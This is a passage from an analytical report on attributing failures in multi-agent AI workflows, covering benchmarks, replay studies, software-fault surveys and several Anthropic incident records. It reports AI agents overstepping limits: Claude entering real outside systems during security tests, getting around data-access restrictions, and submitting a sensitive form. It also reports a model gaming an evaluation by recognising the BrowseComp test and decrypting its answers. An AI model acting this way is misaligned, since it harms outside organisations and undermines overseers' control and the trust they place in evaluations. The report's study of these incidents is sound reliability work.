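A random choice of step would be right about 11 per cent of the time in a trace of nine steps and 3 per cent of the time in one of 29. The newer models do far better, but a developer who relied on them would still look at the wrong step in about half of the short traces and most of the long ones. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages for long traces are consistent with a test set of 28 traces, so the gap in step accuracy between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 amounts to one trace.

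*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), an overview of agent testing, also lists failure attribution in long runs as an open problem, because a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

### Whether models are poor diagnosticians

Low step accuracy could mean that models miss the decisive step, or that some failures have no single decisive step.

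Several results support the view that models are poor at diagnosing failures, because their accuracy rises when researchers present the same run differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the long traces and added a short reminder of the instructions the human annotators had followed. GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6 to 24 per cent. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a model identifies the wrong step from the raw log but the right one from a graph of how the steps depend on one another.

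Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the step that the benchmark labels as the error. For the small open model Qwen 7B, the probe found the labelled step in 47.6 per cent of short traces, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer, which raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's answers to 30.2 per cent. They conclude that models contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers.

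The probes learned from the benchmark's own labels, however, so they may have scored well by recognising the kind of step that annotators tend to blame. A probe on Qwen 0.5B found the labelled step in 36.5 per cent of short traces, not far below the 42.9 per cent that Sonnet 5 achieved by giving a written answer. A model that small is unlikely to have diagnosed the failures.

Higher accuracy on Who&When cannot show whether every failure has a decisive step, because the benchmark assigns exactly one to each failure. Its annotators had to name a single agent and a single step even when several agents had made mistakes. The same assumption underlies the probes, since Zheng and colleagues trained them on traces with one labelled step each.

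### What the definition does with several causes

The repair test gives different results depending on how the causes combine. In these invoice cases, the test changes only the action in question, and the later agents then work as usual.

| How the causes combine | Invoice example | Effect of correcting one | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error is enough, and there are no others | The matching agent accepts an order far outside its tolerance | The payment is right | That error |
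| Several variations are all necessary | The shortened name, inexact amount, low risk score and late supplier file in the Tarn Fixings case | The payment is stopped, whichever one is corrected | The earliest in the trace |
| Two errors are each enough | The match report names the wrong firm, and the payment agent uses an account that is not in the supplier file | The payment is still wrong | None qualifies |

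In the Tarn Fixings case, the rule would select the shortened name because it comes first in the trace. The dataset would then list the reading agent as responsible, although that agent followed its instructions. The late supplier file would be missing from the dataset because the trace does not record it. A benchmark built this way records a resonance failure as a component failure.

Who&When's annotators noticed the difficulty. Each of the three was uncertain about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's failures, they considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. Five involved coordination between agents, and in seven the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than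 one problem.)

One coordination case shows why a single label can be arbitrary. The orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so this was not a resonance failure, but blaming only one would leave out the other's mistake.

Uncertain labels explain part of the low accuracy. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 per cent of the 15 clear cases but only 7 per cent of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 24 per cent. Both groups are small, but GPT-5 missed nearly half of the labels even in the clear cases, so poor diagnosis is also part of the explanation.

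### When experts disagree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that keeps experts' disagreements instead of resolving them. Three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and could mark any number of them. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent.

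The benchmark scores models by how highly they rank the steps that most experts marked. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long traces, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.31. From results like these, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This goes further than the evidence, because a model can rank several plausible steps well and still be unable to identify the one whose correction would have saved the run.

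Disagreement among experts is also weaker evidence for multiple causes than it may seem. One expert may have overlooked an error that another saw, or they may differ over what counts as an error. In an example from the same paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and marks a step that writes code instead as an error, while another finds the code acceptable. They disagree about the limits of acceptable behavior, which nobody had set before the run.

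People agree more when they are asked for one answer. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in complete traces. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Many failures therefore have a step that stands out to trained readers. But asking readers to name one step also encourages them to pick the most conspicuous mistake, and a resonance failure does not consist of conspicuous mistakes.

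### Replaying failed runs

Replays provide more direct evidence about causes, because the researcher changes a step and sees what happens. In DoVer, a language model divides a failed run into separate attempts and suggests what went wrong in each. The system tests each suggestion three times by returning to the suspected step, editing the plan or an instruction, and letting the agents continue from there. Ma and colleagues count a suggestion as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit but make little progress. Many replays are inconclusive, often because the agents cannot carry out the edit.

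| Tasks | Suggestions tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research questions (AssistantBench) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| General questions of mixed difficulty (GAIA) | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier general questions (GAIA, first level) | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is the best evidence in these studies that some failures have no single decisive step. The original steps may still have been faulty, because correcting one output can also stop a fault cascade. An edit may also give the agents a better plan than they needed, so a successful replay does not prove that the original plan was a mistake.

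Chance could also account for some of the confirmed suggestions. Suppose that agents which have failed once have a 20 per cent chance of success whenever they try again from the suspected step. Without any useful edit, at least two of three replays would then succeed with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10 per cent, compared with the 15 to 16 per cent confirmed on the harder tasks. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods, which repaired none of 26 failures. But those methods begin at the end of the failed run, so they do not measure how often a fresh attempt from the middle would succeed. Replaying each run from the same step without an edit would.

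To identify a resonance failure, a researcher would need replays and limits written down in advance. Huo and colleagues describe AgentRx, a tool that comes close to supplying the limits. A language model lists the conditions a correct run should satisfy, and the tool checks every step against them. If developers fixed such conditions before the run, a failed run with no violations would be a candidate for resonance. They could then replay it, changing one variation at a time to another permitted value. The case for resonance would be strong if several of these changes each prevented the failure, even though every original output had been acceptable.

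### Faults traced to the code

The strongest case for the component view comes from software repairs. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 385 problem reports and code changes, drawn from 13,602 in 40 open-source projects for building or running agents, and sorted the faults into 34 types. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned supporting software and infrastructure, while 86 faults concerned reasoning and control.

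The most common root cause, at 28.0 per cent, was a mismatch in data formats, as when one part of the software returns an empty value and the next expects a pair of values. Dependency drift, in which outside software changes and the agent's code is no longer compatible with it, accounted for 21.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues then measured how often each symptom occurred with particular causes.

| Symptom | Most closely associated cause | Cases with that cause |
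|---|---|---|
| Errors when installing other software | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Errors when building the program | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| Unexpected agent behaviour | Complexity in tracking the state of a run | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Errors in communicating with the language model | Changes in the model's interface | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Errors that no part of the program handles | Poor passing on of error information | 19 of 45 (42%) |

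Developers can be fairly sure where to look when they see an installation error, but much less sure when agents behave unexpectedly, which includes repeating steps and failing to coordinate. Unexpected agent behaviour is also the symptom closest to the failures that concern FRAM analysts. In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8 per cent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, but some asked for better coverage of coordination between agents.

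Shah and colleagues' selection method favours component failures. They used closed reports and accepted code changes, and removed reports that developers could not reproduce, which is sensible for a study of software faults. But a failure caused by several coinciding random variations will often disappear when a developer runs the same input again, so the report may never enter the sample. The study is therefore good evidence that broken or incompatible parts cause many failures, but it cannot show how rare resonance failures are.

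Many of the faults also lie between components. Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often begin where parts that change independently must stay compatible. Most such mismatches differ from resonance because one incompatible change is enough to cause the failure, without any coincidence.

Concurrency was the root cause of five faults, which come closer to failures that emerge from ordinary variability. In the agent framework Pydantic AI, simultaneous requests could interfere with one another while renewing a shared login credential. A single request would have done no harm, and the failure depended on when the others arrived. The developers treated the missing coordination as a defect and repaired it, so the case entered the dataset as a fault in the code.

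## Incident reports and observed deployments

Failures in everyday use would be the most direct evidence of resonance in agent workflows, but few organisations yet run workflows in which it could easily occur. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government based on consultations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, reports that in mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely designed them to work together. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools start several worker agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

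Customer-facing systems with more than one agent usually had a simple design in which a first agent passed the query to a specialist and the two did not discuss it. Often only one agent was active at a time. The specialist received the whole original context, so little could go missing at the hand-off. In the invoice workflow, the same design would have shown the matching agent the full name "Tarn Fixings (Northern) Ltd".

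Agents can also affect one another without anybody planning it. Reid and colleagues mention assistants that work for different members of staff and interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. An organisation is unlikely to set limits on interactions it does not know about.

This account comes from conversations, not a survey, and the report thanks only ten people for advice on industry practice. Its definition of an agent requires a loop of planning, acting and observing, which excludes some fixed pipelines of model calls. Those pipelines also have hand-offs, so exposure may be somewhat greater than the report suggests.

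With so few workflows in use, a lack of known resonance failures would prove little. If someone followed 50 workflows for a year and saw no resonance failure, they could rule out only rates above about 6 per cent per workflow per year (roughly 3 divided by 50), with 95 per cent confidence.

### Six cases

The AI company Anthropic published the main record of each case in the table. Four cases are incidents that affected users or outside organisations, and two are setbacks in a mathematics project.

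| Case | Agents involved | Stated cause | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude gives worse answers, August and September 2025 | No team of agents | Three infrastructure bugs | Overlapping component failures |
| Claude Code gives worse results, March and April 2026 | No team of agents described | Two product decisions and one bug | Component failure, with a delay in detection that resembles resonance |
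| Claude enters real systems during security tests, disclosed July and September 2026 | Number not stated | A test environment wrongly connected to the internet | Component failure |
| Claude takes unintended actions on real websites, disclosed October 2026 | Number not stated | Persistence when blocked, and unclear task limits | Mostly component failure, but the record is thin |
| First attempts at a computer-checked proof fail, 2026 | Several, number not stated | Agents lost track of the project's state | Unclear |
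| Runs on one shared machine stop, 2026 | About 100 per run | Memory, disk space or processor time ran out | Possibly a resonance failure |

The two sets of cases that drew the most attention are the least useful for judging resonance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four types of action, including submitting a sensitive form when Claude should not have and getting around restrictions on data access. Anthropic reports minimal impact. It left out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the sequence of events in each case.

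An agent that works around a known restriction has exceeded its limits, so the case is a component failure. But the limits were not always clear. According to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary. If nobody had set a limit beforehand, whether the case counts as a component failure depends on a limit written afterwards.

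Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The error therefore arose at a hand-off between two organisations and reached the model through a false instruction. According to Fortune (2026), the model limited the error's effects in one case by stopping after it concluded that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise.

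In the 2025 case, three separate bugs looked like one diffuse problem. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the text, and the third affected the step that picks out the most probable next words. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so user reports did not point to a single cause.

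On 5 August the first bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August Anthropic made an apparently unrelated change to how it distributed requests among servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the bug affected 16 per cent of requests. The change would not have caused this harm without the bug. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted requests.

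### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next spring, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasons for less time by default | 4 March to 7 April | To avoid delays so long that the program seemed frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
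| The software clears old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | To make sessions cheaper and faster to resume | A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | To make a wordy new model more concise | Scores fell by 3 per cent on one test |

The dates of the three changes count against reading Anthropic's phrase "broad, inconsistent degradation" as a description of resonance. The first two changes overlapped for less than two weeks, and the third began six days after the second had ended. No session could have been affected by all three at once, so the overall effect mostly reflects combined complaints about separate changes.

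The changes also fit the definitions differently. The second was clearly a component failure because it contained a bug. The first was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic made after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic found this acceptable but many users did not, so the classification depends on whose limit is applied.

The third change is the best candidate for a harmful combination of acceptable parts. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic reports that it reduced coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers found the problem by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time and repeating a broader set of tests. Removing a line can show only that it is necessary for the harm. To show that the harm needs a combination, they would also have to add the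 line to the old instructions and find little or no effect. Anthropic plans to keep testing each line's effect. For 20 lines, that means 20 tests, and testing every pair would take another 190.

Resonance better describes how the bug went unnoticed. People and software reviewed the code, automated tests ran, and staff used the product themselves. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it. One affected how messages queued on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. User reports were also hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in feedback. Nothing in the company's postmortem suggests that either experiment was defective, but together these conditions helped delay the discovery of a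 real defect. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Besides affecting Claude's memory, each deletion prevented the software from reusing stored text from earlier requests, so it had to process that text again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A FRAM analyst would draw this effect as a second coupling from the same function.

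The postmortem describes one agent working with a user and mentions no hand-offs between agents in the affected sessions. The case is therefore evidence about the software and organisation around an agent, and only indirectly about multi-agent workflows.

### What an analyst could have included beforehand

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a fair reconstruction must use only what Anthropic's staff could have known by 25 March, the day before the bug reached users. Staff could have known that many of their colleagues used versions of Claude Code built for testing new features, and that some users returned to old sessions. They also knew from the 2025 case that problems affecting different users at different times are hard to recognise from complaints. They could not have known that the new code would clear Claude's reasoning at every turn.

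A small FRAM model based on that information might have had these functions.

| Function | Output | Variation that staff could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| To set the default reasoning time | Default setting | Changes as staff respond to complaints about delay or quality |
| To trim the history of an idle session | Reasoning available at the next turn | Depends on how long the user has been away |
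| To prepare a version for staff | Staff version | Differs from the public version while experiments run |
| To test a release | Test results | Precise only for the versions and kinds of session tested |
| To interpret user feedback | Decision to investigate | Slow when complaints differ |

The staff version is used to test releases, so an analyst would ask whether results from new sessions on it are precise enough to approve a change that affects old sessions on the public version. A sensible test would be to leave a public session idle for more than an hour, resume it, and ask Claude why it made its earlier edits.

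That check might have caught the bug, but it might also have missed it, because the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The tester would have needed to vary the display as well. A FRAM model could have included "display of reasoning" as a function, but in March there was little reason to connect it with Claude's memory.

A fault-tree analyst could have started from the top event "users get worse results and nobody at Anthropic finds out why for a week". An AND gate would connect this event to its two conditions, that something reduces quality and that every check misses it. "The software deletes reasoning that Claude still needs" would be a natural basic event, since Anthropic was about to ship a feature that deleted reasoning. The tree could also have shown why several checks offered less protection than they seemed to.

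Suppose, with invented figures, that automated tests, evaluations and staff use each miss 10 per cent of bugs. If they miss them independently, one bug in 1,000 gets past all three. Now suppose that 5 per cent of bugs appear only in resumed sessions, which none of the three covers. The share that escapes is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about one in 20, which is 51 times as many. An engineer would call this a common-cause failure of the checks. The tree can put a number on the blind spot, but only after someone has noticed it. The FRAM model gives the analyst a reason to look, because the version and the state of the session are things that testing depends on.

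Both reconstructions emphasize idle sessions because hindsight shows that they mattered. An analyst in March might have worried as much about very long sessions, very large files or users who switch models halfway through a task. Listing idle sessions among 40 such worries would have helped only if they ranked near the top. The postmortem mentions neither a FRAM model nor a fault tree, so the case shows that both methods could represent the problem, but not that either would have predicted it.

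### A proof by 1,000 agents

Resilience engineers also study work that goes well, and a mathematics project provides a detailed example with a large number of agents.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean, a language whose software can verify each step of a proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a second run with far more agents and less help.

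| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for such proofs | A general-purpose database and a shared code repository |
| Text written by the model | About 6 billion tokens | One-third as much |
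| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |

The second team received 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones. It also had a one-sentence outline of the proof route, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results proved in the earlier run. The lead divided up and assigned the work. Helpers used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. Each wrote proofs on a separate branch and submitted them to the main one, where a grader checked them.

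Claiming tasks in a shared record addresses a problem Anthropic had seen in other groups, where similar agents independently made the same choice. This method also worked on a smaller scale in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler. The agents locked tasks to avoid duplicating work and resolved frequent conflicts between their changes.

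### What went wrong on the way

Anthropic reports that the first agents in the August project had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, adds that the agents also duplicated work. The project recovered when the agents moved to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could look up what remained to be proved instead of relying on its own memory, and search for results that others had already proved.

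Neither published account describes what individual agents did in the failed attempts. If some agents forgot their instructions, these were component failures. If each agent made reasonable choices based on slightly outdated information about the project, the result was closer to resonance. The traces might show which happened.

A second problem arose when teams of about 100 agents shared one machine. Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of these runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. This could be a clear case of resonance in a real team of agents, since many acceptable demands can add up to an unacceptable total. But they may simply have chosen too small a machine, or one agent may have used far too much.

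An invented example shows which data would distinguish the first two explanations. Suppose that each of 100 agents uses 2 gigabytes of memory on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the machine has 220. The average total is 200. If the agents' needs vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 10, and the machine is short of memory about 2.3 per cent of the time. With a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of agents, perhaps because they tend to check their proofs at the same moments, the variance rises from 100 to

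100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090.

The standard deviation is then 33, and the machine is short of memory about 27 per cent of the time, although the average agent uses no more than before. If the average total had been 250, the machine would have been too small even without a coincidence. Martin and colleagues do not report memory use per agent, so their case could be either.

Their remedy worked whichever explanation was correct. In the 1,000-agent run, they gave every agent a separate virtual machine instead of setting a tighter limit for each one, so one agent could no longer use up another's memory.

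### How machine checking damped variation

Lean kept much of the agents' ordinary variability from causing harm. Two agents can prove the same statement with different methods, names and lengths, and a third agent can build on either proof because it relies only on the statement. In the invoice workflow, by contrast, the next agent had to work from whatever wording it received.

Checking also stops small error rates from adding up. The August proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in the whole proof would be

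1 − 0.9999<sup>29,500</sup> ≈ 0.95.

Lean rejects a faulty proof when an agent submits it, so the mistake does not pass into later work. Valid pieces of a failed attempt can also be reused. About 7 per cent of the substantial lines in the August proof came from the attempts that had collapsed.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but not whether the statement is the intended one. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched the standard version in Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also confirms that the proof contains no placeholders, which would let an author skip a step. Lean's checks did not cover the two problems that disrupted the project, duplicated work and a shortage of memory.

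The success is good evidence that 1,000 agents can combine their work when a program can check each result exactly. It is weaker evidence about the value of any one arrangement, because the second run used a newer model and could draw on results from the first. It also provides little evidence about office work, where no program can check from the words "Tarn Fixings" alone which of two firms a company owes. Reid and colleagues likewise regard software engineering as an exception, because programs can test its results and errors show up quickly.

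### What incident records leave out

Investigators write postmortems to find something they can fix, so postmortems tend to focus on component failures. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's engineers looked for the "root cause", found a bug and fixed it. That was the right priority for users. But the postmortem covers the two experiments that hid the bug in a single sentence. It omits when they ran and how they hid the bug, which a FRAM analyst would need to know.

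Reid and colleagues (2026) warn that a system of several agents may have no single point of failure to locate, and that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions if the logs are poor. Experts already disagree about which step was decisive even when they read complete traces of failed runs. An incident database that allows one system and one cause per entry would record a failure with no single cause as a component failure or leave the cause blank, so a later search for interactions would miss it.

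Near misses are even less likely to be recorded, because nobody has a loss to explain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several misconfigured test environments, which became known only because the company searched its recent internal tests. Models had used the mistakes without compromising anything outside the environments.

Even serious incidents can go undetected. Fortune reports that none of the organisations affected by the security tests had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search omitted some tests that also had internet access. One of the omitted tests contained a fourth incident, from January, which became known only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet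 access, and found no other case as serious.

Searches of this kind work because internet access leaves recognisable signs, such as web addresses, but a resonance failure may leave no such signs. In the Tarn Fixings case, every message in the trace would look normal, so a scan for errors would miss the failure. An investigator would have to work back from the wrong payment, which is possible only if somebody notices it.

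Outside evidence can partly correct for an operator's point of view. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). Laurenzo found that Claude had begun editing code before researching the problem, where it had previously researched first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely matched the postmortem, although the postmortem did not confirm every claim Laurenzo made. Such an audit can show that behaviour has changed, but a user cannot see the internal experiments that made the change hard to find.

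All six cases also come from a single company, so they do not show how often agents fail elsewhere. Anthropic has published unusually specific material on interactions between agents. For example, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), which describes how a model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers, has separate sections on contamination between agents and on amplification by groups of agents. A company that publishes less may have fewer incidents or may only report fewer of them.

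### A practitioner's forecast

Some reliability specialists expect clearer cases soon. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software incidents, responds in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) to software developer Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents should deal first with faults in running software and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Hochstein expects some teams to adopt the idea and the agents to succeed in many cases.

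Hochstein sees the danger in complex incidents where agents try to repair the system without asking for help and make it worse. The people who then step in have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be intervening. Hochstein points out that unexpected behaviour by automatic controls contributed to serious aviation accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX. Hochstein also concluded from a recent security incident involving OpenAI's agents that agents can pursue a goal in ways no human colleague would consider reasonable.

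This is a forecast based on analogy, and the post describes no case in which agents on call made an outage worse. The forecast does not depend on resonance, since one bad repair by one agent would be enough. But repairs that are safe individually could also cause an overload when combined. Suppose ten servers share work that would fully occupy seven. A repair agent may restart two servers at a time, and a second agent may take two out of service to install updates. If only one agent acts, the remaining eight servers run at 88 per cent of capacity. If both act at once, the remaining six would need to run at 117 per cent. The overloaded servers slow down, and the repair agent treats them as faulty and starts restarting them too.

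Both agents would have obeyed their limits when the overload began, so an investigator could call the overload a resonance failure with some confidence. This would require a record of what each agent was allowed to do, when it acted and how busy the servers were then. A log with only the first error message would suggest a slow server.
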